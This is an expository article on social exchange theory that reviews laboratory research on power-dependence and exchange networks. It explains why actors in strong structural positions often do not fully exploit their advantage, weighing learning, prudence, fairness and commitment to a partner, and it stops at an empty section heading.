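# Why actors with structural power in exchange networks often do not fully exploit it

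## Exchange networks, dependence and structural power

Social exchange theory, a branch of sociology and social psychology, studies how people, firms and other groups obtain things they value from one another. Suppose a factory buys one batch of a part each week from one of three workshops. The workshops make the part equally well and have no other customers. Each week two of them sell nothing, which gives them good reason to ask for less the next week. The factory can wait while the price falls, and could eventually pay barely more than the part costs to make. In experiments with real money at stake, people in a position like the factory's often settle for less favorable terms than this.

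The factory and any one workshop have an exchange relation because each can provide something the other values and they can deal with each other repeatedly. An exchange network consists of three or more actors, who may be people or groups, and the exchange relations that join them. Early theorists looked mainly at people and pairs. According to *Social Exchange Networks*, by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel, George Homans explained exchange by the rewards people had already received and Peter Blau by the rewards they expected. The sociologist Richard Emerson combined the two approaches and moved attention to the network around each pair.

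### Power as dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated power as a property of a relation between two actors and objected to statements such as "X is powerful", because the same person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another. B's power over A comes from A's dependence on B, which increases with how much A wants what B can provide and decreases with how easily A can get it elsewhere. A job in a distant town therefore does less to free an employee from an employer than a job across the street. Emerson left it to experiments to determine exactly how value and alternatives combine.

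Emerson then defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could potentially overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A. In symbols:

Pab = Dba, and Pba = Dab.

Suppose the owner of one workshop comes into money and no longer cares much about sales. The owner now wants the factory's business less, so the factory has less power over the workshop. If a second factory opens nearby instead, the owner wants customers as much as ever but can find one elsewhere, so the first factory's power also falls. Emerson gave the example of two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns deciding what to play. A third child, C, moves in and meets A but not B. A now needs B less, so B has less power over A, although B wants to play as much as before and has done nothing differently. Emerson expected A to come slowly to dominate B, even if none of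 the children understood what had happened.

Later experiments varied the value of exchanges as well as the alternatives available. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a 1978 study in which Karen Cook and Emerson gave every participant the same number of partners but made exchanges with the central person worth more. The central person's advantage persisted, while in a network where all exchanges had equal value, the differences in earnings became very small. In *The value of exchange*, Molm found that actors used more power over one partner when their exchanges with other partners were worth more. This effect was about as strong as the effect of those other partners' availability.

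When two parties depend on each other, relative power is the difference between their dependences, and total power is their sum. Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that a workshop's dependence on a factory is 7 and the factory's dependence on the workshop is 1. The factory then has power 7 over the workshop, and the workshop has power 1 over the factory, so the factory's relative power is 6 and total power is 8. If the two develop a specialised part together, each finds the other harder to replace, and both dependences might rise by 3, to 10 and 4. The factory's relative power would still be 6, but total power would be 14, and each side could influence the other more than before.

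Lawler and Yoon (1995), in *Structural Power and Emotional Processes in Negotiation*, argue against the common idea that one party's gain in power must be the other's loss. Total power and relative power also affect bargaining differently. Total power reflects how much both sides lose if they fail to agree, while relative power affects whether they can find terms that satisfy both. Earlier research on single negotiations, which Lawler and Yoon summarise, found agreement more likely when total dependence was higher and when the two parties' dependences were closer to equal.

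Emerson thought unequal relations were unstable because the stronger party's demands give the weaker party a reason to change them. The workshops could lose interest in the trade or find other customers. They could also make the factory value the relation more, for instance by giving it special status, or they could unite and bargain as one seller. Cook and Gillmore tested this last option in 1984, in a study that Neuhofer and colleagues review. Two weaker participants facing a stronger one formed coalitions when they had the chance, and the coalition and the stronger participant then split the profits almost equally. Coalitions formed more often in more unequal networks.

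### How relations connect

An actor's power depends on how a deal with one partner affects deals with the others, not just on how many partners the actor has. In a negatively connected network, dealing with one partner rules out dealing with another in the same round. For example, when the factory that needs one batch a week buys from one workshop, it doesn't buy from the other two. In a positively connected network, in Emerson's original sense, a deal in one relation encourages a deal in another. A furniture maker who buys timber from a sawmill, for instance, has more to sell to shops. Neuhofer and colleagues use "positively connected" more loosely, for any network in which an actor can deal with more than one partner per round.

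Emanuelson (2013), in *An Elementary Theory of Social Structure*, distinguishes network positions by three numbers: how many partners an actor has, how many deals the actor can benefit from, and how many the actor must complete to benefit at all. Suppose a factory can buy from three workshops. If it needs only one batch, it has more partners than it can use, and two workshops must go without a sale. If it can use a batch from each, and each batch is useful alone, no workshop is excluded, and each price is the same as if the factory and that workshop were the only two parties. The factory's position is worst if it needs a different part from each workshop to build anything. Once it has paid two workshops, failing to agree with the third would waste both purchases, so the third can hold out for more. A diagram of the network would look the same in all three cases, with one actor in the centre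 and three around it.

### Strong-power and weak-power networks

Nearly all the experiments on restraint use negatively connected networks, and the size of the advantage varies greatly among them. In a strong-power network, some actors always have a partner. The others can exchange only with these favoured actors, and at least one of them is left without a partner in every round. In Emanuelson's example, which reverses the factory case, one seller, A, has a single DVD, and three buyers each value it at $36 and have no other seller.

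To predict the price, Emanuelson uses a quantity called resistance, which weighs how far an offer falls short of a person's best hope against how much better it is than no deal:

R = (Pmax − P) / (P − Pcon).

Here P is the person's payoff under the offer, Pmax the best payoff the person could hope for, and Pcon the payoff if the two fail to agree. People settle where their resistances are equal. If the seller had only one buyer, each would hope for $35 at best, leaving the other $1, and each would get nothing without a deal. Their resistances would then be equal at $18 each.

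With three buyers, the seller no longer gets nothing when one negotiation fails, because the seller can take another buyer's offer. If that offer is $18 and nothing else changes, the point of equal resistance moves to about $24. A rival buyer who would otherwise get nothing can match that price. Once the seller can fall back on $24, the next agreement is near $27, the one after that is near $29, and the price keeps rising until it reaches $35, which leaves the winning buyer $1. The seller does not need to threaten anyone, because the buyers raise the price by competing to avoid being left out.

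In a weak-power network, some actors are more likely than others to be left out, but nobody's advantage is as one-sided as in a strong-power network. *The seeds of weak power* (Markovsky, Skvoretz and colleagues, 1993) introduced the idea as an extension of earlier theory. The standard example is four people in a line, B–A–A–B, each of whom can make one deal per round. Each end person can deal only with their neighbour, whereas each middle person can deal with an end person or the other middle person. If the two middle people deal with each other, both end people are left out. Otherwise, everyone can find a partner.

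The same reasoning gives a prediction for the line. Suppose each middle person picks one of two neighbours at random. The two middle people pick each other one time in four, so an end person has a 75 per cent chance of a deal and a middle person is certain of one. Emanuelson (2005), in *Improving the Precision and Parsimony of Network Exchange Theory*, includes these chances in the resistance formula by letting each person's fallback and best hope rise with the chance of finding a partner. When each pair has 24 points to divide, the middle person has a fallback of 12 and a best hope of 24, while the end person has a fallback of 9 and a best hope of 21. Equal resistance then gives the middle person 13.5 points and the end person 10.5. In the experiments, the middle people averaged 13.65 points in an early period and 13.50 in a late one.

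The two kinds of network therefore leave very different amounts of room for restraint. In the line, a middle person's predicted share is only a point and a half above an equal split, so someone who takes exactly half gives up little. In the DVD market, a seller who splits equally gives up $17 of a possible $35.

### Two forms of exchange and the laboratory method

In negotiated exchange, both parties agree on binding terms before either benefits, as when colleagues settle in advance how to divide the work on a project. In reciprocal exchange, each party gives separately, without knowing whether or when the other will give back, as when neighbours do each other occasional favours. Molm, Peterson and Takahashi (1999) argue in *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* that the two forms expose people to different risks and so affect how they use power.

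Most experiments on negotiated exchange follow a design that Neuhofer and colleagues trace to a 1983 study by Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi. Experimenters randomly assign each participant a position in a network, which the participant keeps throughout. Participants do not meet, but sit at separate computers and exchange offers and counter-offers on how to divide a fixed pool of points with a partner. If the two fail to agree before time runs out, both earn nothing for that round. The procedure repeats over many rounds, and participants earn money according to their points.

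This design rules out most of the ways Emerson expected weaker actors to improve their situation. Participants cannot find new partners, and they can form a coalition only if the experimenters provide for it. So if the person in the strong position takes less than the structure allows, a change in the network is not the reason.

Experiments differ in what participants know. Cook and colleagues restricted information in 1983 to limit how much people's views about fair shares affected the bargaining. Many later experimenters gave full information, meaning that everyone knows the size of the pool, the shape of the network and their own place in it. In Emanuelson's 2005 data, each screen also showed everyone's payoffs. This matters for studies of restraint because participants who cannot see what their partners earn may not know that they are getting more, so it is hard to attribute any restraint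 they show to fairness.

Participants' positions were fixed in the 1983 design, but Emanuelson's experiments also rotated the undergraduate volunteers until each had occupied every position in the network, which gave them similar opportunities for profit overall. Rotation evens out personality differences between positions. It may also make it easier to accept a large share going to the middle position, since a person who does badly at the end of the line will soon have a turn in the middle.

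### Having power and using it

Structural power is the capacity to obtain favourable terms because of one's position in a network. Power use is the unequal division that an advantaged actor obtains. Emerson drew the distinction in 1962 by describing power as a potential that people explore, test and occasionally employ, and that exists even when nobody employs it. The DVD seller's structural power is the same whether the disc sells for $18 or $35. At $18, an equal split, the seller has used none of it. At $27, the seller has used a little over half, $9 of the $17 between an equal split and the $35 maximum that the position allows.

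Emerson also wrote that power becomes visible only when the stronger party makes a demand that the weaker one would prefer to refuse. Later work on networks suggests this condition is too strict. Lawler and Yoon note that network position affects bargaining whether or not people are aware of their power. For example, even if the DVD seller knows nothing about the network and makes no demands, accepting the highest offer each time will still lead to a price near $35, provided the bidding goes on long enough.

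A price may therefore end up below $35 because the experiment ended before competing buyers had bid it up that far, or because the buyers stopped raising their offers. Otherwise the seller must have turned down a better offer or asked for less than a buyer would have paid.

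## How much of their advantage powerful actors use

Judging whether someone has held back requires knowing how much they could have taken. The smallest network that gives one person a clear advantage is a line of three people, B–A–C. A can make only one deal per round, with either B or C, and the two who deal divide 24 points. B and C cannot deal with each other, so one of them earns nothing each round.

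Suppose A and B split the points 12–12 in the first round. C has earned nothing, so C offers A 13 points in round 2, and A accepts. B, now left out, offers 14 in round 3, and A's share keeps rising by a point each round until it reaches 23 in round 12. The bidding stops there because anyone who offered 24 would keep nothing. From then on, B and C each earn one point when A deals with them and nothing when A does not.

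Like the DVD seller, A only has to accept the larger offer each time. Two reactions could drive such a sequence: people who miss out may concede more next time, and people who make a deal may ask for more next time. In *Responses to Social Exchange and Social Exclusion in Networks*, Thye, Lovaglia and Markovsky (1997) found that people conceded significantly more after missing out than they raised their demands after a deal. B's and C's concessions therefore drive most of the sequence. People with several possible partners also tended to ask for more from the partner they had just dealt with, but not from those they had passed over. In the line, A would ask B for more after a deal with B but would not ask C for more, which makes C's next offer look even better.

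To stay at 12, A would therefore have to turn down 13 from C and later perhaps 15 or 18, as people do when they stay with one partner.

### Cook and Emerson's experiment

In the experiment reported in *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (Cook and Emerson, 1978), the people in central positions used only part of their power. Cook and Emerson gave them this advantage by making deals with them worth more than other deals. They thought research on exchange had focused too much on pairs, when power and fairness both depend on the wider structure.

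Differences in what deals are worth can produce power even if nobody ever misses a deal. Suppose four people can all deal with one another, and a deal with the central person is worth 24 points while any other deal is worth 8. The four can form two pairs, but the two people in the pair without the central person will get only about 4 points each. Either of them would do better by offering the central person 19 points and keeping 5. The central person's current partner must then match that offer or settle for about 4. The central person's share will rise to 19 or 20, a little less than A can get in the three-person line, because the others can still earn about 4 points each by dealing among themselves.

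Cook and Emerson found that participants' positions affected how they bargained, even though participants did not know which position they held or how much power it gave them. Chance and personality could explain an earnings gap in the early rounds, but not why the gap lasted only in the networks where deals with the central person were worth more.

Concerns about equity also limited the use of power. The participants did not know at first how unequal their earnings were. When they found out, the powerful participants began to ask for less and the less powerful ones began to ask for more, so the powerful were responsible for only part of the change. For example, if a central person who had been getting 19 now asked for 17, and the others refused to offer more than 15, any deal between those figures would reflect both the central person's restraint and the others' resistance.

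Cook and Emerson also found that commitment got in the way of power use, since more committed participants used less power. They defined commitment as an attachment that leads people to deal repeatedly with the same partner, and measured it as the share of a person's opportunities to deal that went to one partner. But this measure overlaps with power use itself. In the bidding sequence, A gets to 23 by changing partners every round, so anyone who changes partners less often will probably earn less, whatever the reason. The correlation alone does not show whether attachment held the powerful back or whether people who were content with an even split saw no reason to switch.

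Cook and Emerson also found that women formed stronger commitments to their partners than men did when power was unequal. If commitment does reduce power use, women in the central position would probably take less than men would, so the average restraint in an experiment could depend on how many of the participants were women. Cook and Emerson thought commitment marked the main difference between economic and social theories of exchange. In a market where traders are interchangeable, nobody has a reason to refuse a better price from a stranger.

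The 1983 study by Cook, Emerson, Gillmore and Yamagishi, whose design later experimenters adopted, used a five-person network. Its best-known result is that the person in the middle is not always the strongest. If five people in a line can each make one deal, at most two deals are possible, so one person misses out. That can be the person at either end or the one in the middle. The second and fourth people are the strong ones because they always have a partner available, although the person in the middle looks more central on a diagram.

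### How close people come to the maximum

In research on the three-person line by the sociologist David Willer and others, cited in Borch and Girard's *Predicting Patterns of Exchange in Economic Exchange Networks*, the person in A's position got about 23 of the 24 points. Borch and Girard's own experiments used longer lines, where the strong positions were worth much less. The table gives the average share won by people who could always find a partner, when they were parties to the first deal of a round. The figures for the longer lines come from the last ten rounds, when participants had had time to learn. The last column shows how much of the distance between an equal split and 23 points they covered.

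| People in the line | Average share of 24 points | Part of the range from 12 to 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 23 | all of it |
| 4 | 14.1 | 19% |
| 5 | 17.5 | 50% |
| 6 | 12.4 | 4% |
| 7 | 16.4 | 40% |

Lines with an odd number of people always leave somebody without a deal, and the strong positions in them earned clearly more than those in lines with an even number, where everyone can pair up. The middle people in the four-person line got a share of 14.1, slightly more than the 13.5 points that Emanuelson calculated their position is worth given how likely each person is to find a partner. By that standard, they were not holding back.

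The economist Sharon Rochford and, independently, Cook and Yamagishi proposed a different standard, which theorists now call a balanced outcome. It has to be stable, so that no two people who could deal with each other would both gain by leaving their current partners. The two parties to each deal also divide equally whatever the deal adds to what they could get elsewhere. In the four-person line, this gives each middle person 16 points and each end person 8. A middle person could get 8 elsewhere by offering the other middle person 16, while an end person could get nothing. Their 24-point deal therefore adds 16 points, which they split equally, so the middle person gets 8 plus 8 and the end person gets 8.

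If 16 is the right figure, the middle people gave up about 2 of the 4 points by which it exceeds an equal split, but they gave up nothing if the right figure is 13.5. *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* (2009) describes balanced outcomes as a good match for the experimental data. However, Neuhofer and colleagues report that when Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories in 2008, the theory behind 13.5 came first and Cook and Yamagishi's came ninth. Willer and Emanuelson belong to the school that developed the winning theory, so their ranking is not neutral, but the shares in the four-person line are also nearer to 13.5.

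Emanuelson's own data covered eight weak-power networks, including the four-person line. People in the advantaged positions averaged about 12 to 16 points. The predictions for these networks were also low, so the gap between the averages and 23 points should not be taken as generosity.

The five-person line is harder to explain. Somebody always misses out and can outbid the others, so the second and fourth people should eventually get nearly everything, just as A does. But they got 17.5 points in Borch and Girard's experiments and about 18 in earlier research that Borch and Girard cite. One reason may be that the weaker people miss out less often, so they have less reason to lower their demands. In the three-person line, B and C each miss out about half the time. In the five-person line, estimates that Borch and Girard take from another theory imply that an end person misses out 29 per cent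 of the time and the middle person 42 per cent.

The order of deals within a round also matters. Suppose the second person in the five-person line holds out for more while others make a deal. If the fourth person deals with the fifth, the second person is left at the centre of a three-person line, a position that earned 18.8 points on average in Borch and Girard's data. If the fourth person deals with the third, the second person has only one partner left and earned 13.9. An early deal was worth 17.5, so holding out could gain 1.3 points or lose 3.6. Holding out therefore earns more on average only if the fourth person deals with the fifth more than about 73 per cent of the time.

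In 2008 Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt built this consideration into a theory, which Neuhofer and colleagues summarise. Each deal changes the options of everyone who has not yet made one, so people who see that they might lose their advantage should settle for a more equal split. Someone who settles for 17 for this reason may be getting the most they can from their position, without any concern for the partner.

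The three people left over are in the same arrangement as B, A and C, yet the person in the centre got 18.8 points, about 4 fewer than in a permanent three-person line. This is probably because the line lasts only for the rest of one round, so the two people at the ends cannot carry their disappointment from round to round and offer more each time.

Advantaged people do not always take less than they could. In a simple three-person line with binding deals and repeated rounds, they come close to the maximum. In weak-power networks they get roughly what their position is worth, at least by the more accurate of the theories. They fall short more clearly in larger networks where someone is always left out, and in experiments such as Cook and Emerson's, where people settled on regular partners or learned that their earnings were unequal.

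### Three reasons for a shortfall

If A's share stays below 23, A may be learning slowly, lacking information, or showing restraint. Restraint can be prudent, meaning that A takes less now to gain more over time, or other-regarding, meaning that A accepts a real loss out of concern for fairness or for the partner. Any of these can produce the same average.

Slow learning would lower A's average considerably even if everyone bid as in the example. A would get 12 points in round 1 and 23 in round 12, for an average of 17.5. An experimenter who used this average would conclude that A had used only half of the advantage, although A had never refused a better offer. If the experiment stopped after four rounds, A would have reached only 15 points. Borch and Girard avoid much of this problem by using only the last ten rounds. If A's share is still rising when the experiment ends, the maximum may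 be further off than the data suggest.

Emanuelson tested whether people who do not yet understand a network judge their strength by how many partners they have. If so, those with many partners would do best at the start and lose ground later. Emanuelson compared the highest average from the first two periods of each experiment with the lowest average from the last two, which makes any fall look larger. The later average was lower in all eight networks, but none of the falls was statistically significant. The comparison would also have shown a large rise, but there was none. The participants had full information and took a turn in every position, so they may have had little left to learn.

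Prudent restraint would gain A nothing in the three-person line as described so far. If A turns down 18 points from C to take 12 from B, A loses 6 points, and C will make another offer in the next round anyway. Restraint can benefit A only if the partners can respond to how A treats them, for instance by no longer bidding. Suppose that the experiment lasts 30 rounds and that A can get 23 points in every round while B and C are both bidding. If B stops, A can deal only with C, and the two will split the points 12–12. If A instead takes 20 points in each round, which leaves enough to keep both partners bidding, A earns 600 points in all. Taking 23 for as long as possible earns more than this only if B keeps bidding for at least 22 rounds. If B stops after 15, A earns only 525. A person who cares only about points might therefore take 20, and an observer could easily mistake this for kindness.

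A's restraint is other-regarding if A knows that 23 is available, has nothing to gain later by taking less, and still takes less. Several features of an experiment help to isolate this kind of restraint.

The most direct evidence of whether A held back is a record of the offers. If B and C never offered more than 18, A's share of 18 reflects their reluctance to offer more, and A did not hold back. If C offered 20 and A took 16 from B, A gave up 4 points by choice. Final shares alone don't distinguish these cases, because A ends up well short of 23 in both.

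An announced final round helps to distinguish restraint based on prudence from restraint based on fairness. Prudence gives A no reason to hold back in that round, because B and C cannot respond later. If A has been taking 18 to protect future deals, A should accept a higher offer at the end, whereas an A who thinks 18 is fair should still take 18. Experimenters can get a similar effect in earlier rounds by giving A new partners each time who do not know how A treated the others. They can also replace B and C with computer programs and tell A, who then has nobody to be fair to. If the programs respond to past treatment, though, prudence could still lead A to hold back.

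Information about earnings is harder to use as a test because it affects several things at once. If participants cannot see what others earn, A may not realise that the shares are unequal and so has less reason to be fair. But A is also slower to learn how much the position is worth, so hiding earnings could raise or lower A's share. Revealing them can help A learn this but also make B and C more demanding.

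In Cook and Emerson's experiment, the powerful participants lowered their demands after they learned about the inequality. Slow learning would not explain this, since more information should have helped them use their advantage. Fairness is a natural explanation. But the weaker participants were asking for more at the same time, so the powerful ones may have expected more refusals and asked for less to avoid ending a round with nothing.

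Rotating people through positions creates a similar ambiguity. People who know they will soon be at the end of the line might take less in the hope that others will do the same for them, which would be prudent if the others remember. They might equally take as much as they can, since everybody gets a turn. Neither consideration applies when positions are fixed, as in the 1983 design, where a large share for A means a small one for B and C throughout.

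## How commitment to one partner limits the use of power

A can raise its share to 23 in the three-person line by switching partners, but some participants in Cook and Emerson's experiment kept returning to the same one. Such repeated exchange with one partner despite available alternatives is called behavioural commitment. It can keep A's share far below 23 even if A does not consider fairness.

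### What counts as commitment

Behavioural commitment is a pattern of dealing with the same partner, which an experimenter can measure without asking participants how they feel. Affective commitment is a positive emotional attachment to a partner or to the relation itself. The two often occur together, but not always. Molm, Takahashi and Peterson (2000) measured both in *Risk and trust in social exchange*. Participants who gave to each other without any agreement felt more attached to partners who dealt with them regularly. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, this effect did not appear when participants bargained over binding terms, as A, B and C do. A might therefore deal with B twenty times in a row and feel little attachment to B.

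A person with no alternative can also look committed. If B has nobody to deal with except A, B's repeated deals with A are not evidence of commitment. The usual measure, the share of a person's opportunities that go to one partner, is therefore meaningful only in rounds when another partner was available. Chance also inflates this share. If A tossed a coin to choose between B and C in each of 20 rounds, the partner chosen more often would get about 59 per cent of the deals on average. So a share of 60 per cent is weak evidence of commitment, while a share of 95 per cent would be hard to explain by chance.

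Lawler and Thye's *Social Exchange Theory of Emotions* gives three explanations for why actor A stays with partner B when others offer as much or more. A may have come to value the relation itself, along with the points earned from it. A may return to B out of habit, having learned to associate B with reward. Or the relation may have come to stand for A's tie to another person and become part of A's identity. Lawler and Thye think all three can operate at once, which makes habit hard to separate from the other two.

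An experimenter could raise C's offer in steps to learn something about how much A stays out of habit and how much because A values the relation. If A is weighing the relation against points, A should leave once the offer is high enough, and that offer shows roughly what the relation is worth to A. If A is acting from habit, A might ignore several increases and then switch after finally noticing one.

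### How commitment stops the bidding

A's share rises because the partner A passes over in one round offers more in the next. Now suppose that A deals with B in every round, with 14 points going to A and 10 to B. C is passed over each time and keeps raising its offer, but A does not accept. B is never passed over, so B has no reason to take less than 10, and the split stays the same.

The table compares what the three people would earn over 20 rounds. In the first row, A keeps alternating between B and C, and A's share rises by one point per round from 12 to 23, then stays there.

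| What A does | A earns | B earns | C earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the better offer each round | 394 | 46 | 40 |
| Stays with B at 14–10 | 280 | 200 | 0 |
| Alternates between B and C at 14–10 | 280 | 100 | 100 |

A earns 114 fewer points by staying with B, 29 per cent less than A could have earned. B gains 154 points, of which 114 would otherwise have gone to A and 40 to C.

Commitment to B limits A's use of power only if A does not use C's offers to bargain with B. If A told B each round what C was offering and B matched it, A's share could rise to 23 points without any deal with C. A would appear perfectly committed while using all the power its position gives. Experimenters therefore need to record how the points were divided as well as who dealt with whom.

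In the four-person line, B–A–A–B, the stronger people lose much less by committing to one partner. Emanuelson's formula gives each middle person 13.5 points, assuming an end person has a 75 per cent chance of a deal. If steady pairs raised that chance to 95 per cent, the formula would give each middle person 12.3 points, and if the pairs never broke up, it would predict an equal split. A middle person who pairs off with the neighbour at the end gives up about a point and a half per round, and nobody is left without a deal.

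In a strong-power network, by contrast, the person who misses out will keep bidding, so staying loyal means giving up more every round. If A is getting 14 points from B, A gives up one point by refusing C's offer of 15, but nine by refusing an offer of 23. An experiment Eric Rice reported in 2002 fits this reasoning. Rice let some participants break their agreements, which usually makes people prefer partners they have already tested. These participants formed more commitments in a network where everyone could always find a partner, but not in a T-shaped network where two people missed out in every round. Commitment may therefore be least common in the networks where it would restrain power the most. That would help explain why people in A's position come so close to 23 in the three-person line.

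### Commitment and inequality in the same experiment

Rice also argued that advantaged people who commit to disadvantaged partners undermine their own power, because that power comes from the alternatives they are ignoring. Testing this requires an experiment that varies how committed people are and measures how they divide the points.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Embeddedness*, Molm, Melamed and Whitham (2013) compared people who only bargained with people who bargained within a relationship that also included unilateral giving, such as a firm and a supplier who negotiate a yearly contract but also help each other between contracts. They predicted that the giving would create trust and solidarity, and that people in these mixed relationships would form stronger behavioural commitments and use structural power less when they bargained. The results largely supported both predictions. Neuhofer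 and colleagues report that adding bargaining to a relationship based on giving did not have the same effect.

Commitment rose and inequality fell, as the mechanism predicts. But the experimenters changed the kind of relationship rather than assigning people to commit, so trust could have led people to ask for less even if they had kept changing partners. A cleaner test would randomly assign some people in A's position to stay with one partner for a fixed number of rounds and let the others switch. If the bidding explanation is correct, the first group's share should stop rising even among participants who feel no trust or goodwill towards their partner.

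### Why an advantaged person would stay

A might stay with B because bargaining with C takes time and may fail. Suppose A can be sure of 14 points from B, and would get nothing that round if it tried to deal with C and failed. Trying for 15 points from C is then worthwhile only if the chance of agreement is above 93 per cent. For 23 points, a chance of 61 per cent is enough. Caution can therefore explain why A would ignore a slightly better offer, but it is a poor explanation for why A would still refuse after C has been raising the offer for ten rounds. It is also a weaker explanation if A has time to go back to B after failing with C.

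Powerful people appear to value a predictable partner. Neuhofer and colleagues report that in the 1999 experiment by Molm, Peterson and Takahashi, powerful people who negotiated seemed to prefer to keep dealing with a more dependent partner, although dealing mainly with a less dependent one was potentially more valuable. Lawler and Thye describe reduced uncertainty as the standard explanation of commitment in exchange theory. Repeated deals make a partner more predictable, which biases people towards partners they have already dealt with successfully. The bias should be stronger where no binding agreement prevents partners from cheating.

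Attachment could also explain commitment, but it seems to develop least readily where one partner has an advantage to give up. Lawler and Yoon (1998), in *Network structure and emotion in exchange relations*, found that successful deals produced positive feelings and a sense of unity between partners of equal power, but not between unequal partners. A and B in the three-person line are about as unequal in power as two partners can be, so if A stays with B for 20 rounds, this kind of attachment is probably not the main reason.

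A may also not know what it gives up by staying with B. If A accepts B's offer in the first few seconds of each round, it may never see that C would now offer 18 or 20. This explanation fits Cook and Emerson's experiment better than Emanuelson's, where participants had full information. An experimenter could test it by showing A, at the end of each round, the best offer C was willing to make. If A then began to switch, its earlier restraint would have come from ignorance rather than loyalty.

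Outside the laboratory, staying with one partner may not be a loss. Uzzi (1996) studied clothing firms in New York and found that those organised in networks of close ties were more likely to survive than those that kept their trading partners at arm's length, although this benefit grew only up to a threshold and then reversed. In the laboratory, A earns only the agreed share of the points, so a regular partner cannot make up for a worse price with a favour such as rushing an order in a difficult month. The 114 points that A gives up may therefore overstate the loss from moderate commitment in business.

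### Chosen partners and partners by default

People may stay together because they want to or because they have nobody better. In a structurally enabled relation, the partners prefer each other, while in a structurally induced relation, both would rather deal with someone else but have no alternative. Two colleagues who would have picked each other from the whole office have an enabled relation. Two colleagues who both wanted to work with a third, who had already paired off with somebody else, have an induced one. Both pairs may work together equally often, so counting joint projects would not reveal the difference.

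Lawler, Thye and Yoon (2006), in *Commitment in structurally enabled and induced exchange relations*, created both kinds of relation in an experiment. As they expected, people committed more to relations that gave them a sense of control. Participants in the enabled relation felt more control and more positive emotion, saw the relation as more cohesive and showed more commitment in their behaviour. The network's structure led both pairs to deal with each other, but this mattered less to participants when they also wanted to.

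The experiment measured how committed people became, not how many points an advantaged person would give up for a partner. But it suggests that in an unequal pair, if commitment depends on a sense of control, A, who can choose a partner, should become committed more easily than B. Lawler and Yoon's 1998 results also suggest this. In unequal pairs, a stronger sense of unity made the powerful partner more committed but the weaker partner less committed.

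### The difference between men and women

Cook and Emerson reported that women formed stronger commitments than men when power was unequal, and choice may also matter to this difference. Molm (1986), in *Gender, Power, and Legitimation*, noted that there were several theories of sex differences in the use of power, but few researchers had observed how men and women behave when their positions are unequal. Molm compared the predictions of three of these theories.

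In *Gender Differences in Social Interactions*, Friebel and colleagues (2021) followed students whose early contacts at university gave men and women similar opportunities to befriend either sex, and found that men's and women's friendship networks still developed differently. They then ran a trust game, in which one person sends money to another who can return some of it, and let participants use their experience in the first round to choose partners for the second. One hypothesis in this line of research is that women invest less than men in a new partner but also respond less to news about how much a partner is likely to pay. If so, a woman in A's position would be slower than a man to leave B when C made a better offer.

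Choosing a partner for a trust game is different from refusing C's 23 points. No player in the game has A's structural advantage, so the game cannot confirm that women commit more when power is unequal. Cook and Emerson's result remains a finding about their own participants in the 1970s.

### Whether commitment entrenches an advantage

Commitment could also help the stronger party keep its position. The weaker partner may come to rely on the relation, stop looking for other partners and accept terms that a newcomer would refuse.

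Commitment can increase or reduce a power advantage, depending on which partner loses alternatives. In the earlier example, the workshop's dependence on the factory was 7 and the factory's dependence on the workshop was 1. Suppose the factory buys only from this workshop for several years and the other two workshops close. The factory's dependence might rise to 5, which would reduce its relative power from 6 to 2 and raise total power from 8 to 12. But if the workshop had dropped other customers to serve the factory, its own dependence would have risen and the factory would have gained. Gulati and Sytch (2007), in *Dependence Asymmetry and Joint Dependence*, likewise separate relative from total dependence in relations between firms.

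Neither change can appear in most laboratory networks, because positions are fixed. After 20 rounds with B, A can still go to C, who has earned nothing and may now accept a single point. A has stopped using its power but still has it, and B could lose 9 of the 10 points per round as soon as A changes course. In a market where a neglected C would eventually go out of business, A's commitment would remove the alternative that made A powerful.

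Commitment to a stronger partner may make unequal terms easier to accept. Savage, Apkarian and Park (2022), in *How Exchange Forms and Patterns Affect Perceptions of Predictability*, confirmed earlier findings that disadvantaged people think a partner less fair when they bargain than when they give to each other without an agreement. But the way people dealt with each other offset much of this difference, especially when the disadvantaged person stayed committed to the stronger partner. Feeling fairly treated also affected how far people identified with the group. *Social Exchange and the Maintenance of Order in Status-Stratified Systems* describes an experiment in which white men earned much more than the African-American women with whom they negotiated, yet both sides reported positive feelings. People who feel good about a relation that pays them badly have less reason to try to change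 it.

People who feel content with a partner may still leave, however. At the end of Lawler and Yoon's 1998 experiment, participants could deal with anyone. The advantaged people kept approaching their old partners, but the disadvantaged ones, who had dealt with those partners because the network required it, looked for new partners who had not exploited them.

In preliminary results from an experiment that Molm and Savage ran in 2010 and 2011, participants who had given to each other without agreements were more likely to stay in their network than those who had bargained. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Savage and Sommer (2016) propose that this happens because people with a history of giving are more likely to come to see the network as a group when they have the chance to leave. People who stay are not necessarily trapped, since partners who give freely may also treat them better.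 To show that they are trapped, an experimenter would have to find disadvantaged people who stay for less than they could get elsewhere and whose terms then get worse.

The argument that commitment harms outsiders is more straightforward. In the example, C's earnings fall from 40 points to nothing when A stays with B. A researcher who looked only at completed deals would miss this, because the average division between A and a partner becomes much more equal, from about 20–4 to 14–10. In a larger market, the harm to C also grows when other people commit, because every pair that stops looking for partners leaves fewer people for C to approach.

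A could show the same restraint without shutting C out by alternating between B and C at 14–10. A would give up the same 114 points, and B and C would get 100 each. Lawler and Yoon's experiment offers some evidence that people can restrain themselves without favouring one partner. When participants shared a group identity, those in central positions exploited the others less, although the sense of unity within particular pairs did not change.

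## Uncertainty, trust and the choice of a steady partner

In the three-person line, A knows what C's offer of 23 points is worth, because both will receive whatever they agree on. A factory that accepts the lowest price has no such guarantee, since the parts may arrive late or crack within a month. This uncertainty about how a partner will act or what quality they will deliver gives an advantaged buyer a selfish reason to refuse a stranger's better price.

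Some uncertainty comes from luck, such as a flood at the workshop. The risk of exploitation is the chance that a partner will knowingly gain at one's expense, for instance by using cheaper steel and charging the full price. According to *General Exploitation Theory*, dependence can expose people to exploitation because it makes it harder to resist or leave, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for exploitation. A factory with three eager suppliers depends little on any one of them, but if its staff cannot judge steel by looking at it, any of the three could cheat it. An actor in the stronger bargaining position can therefore still be at risk of exploitation.

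### Trust and assurance

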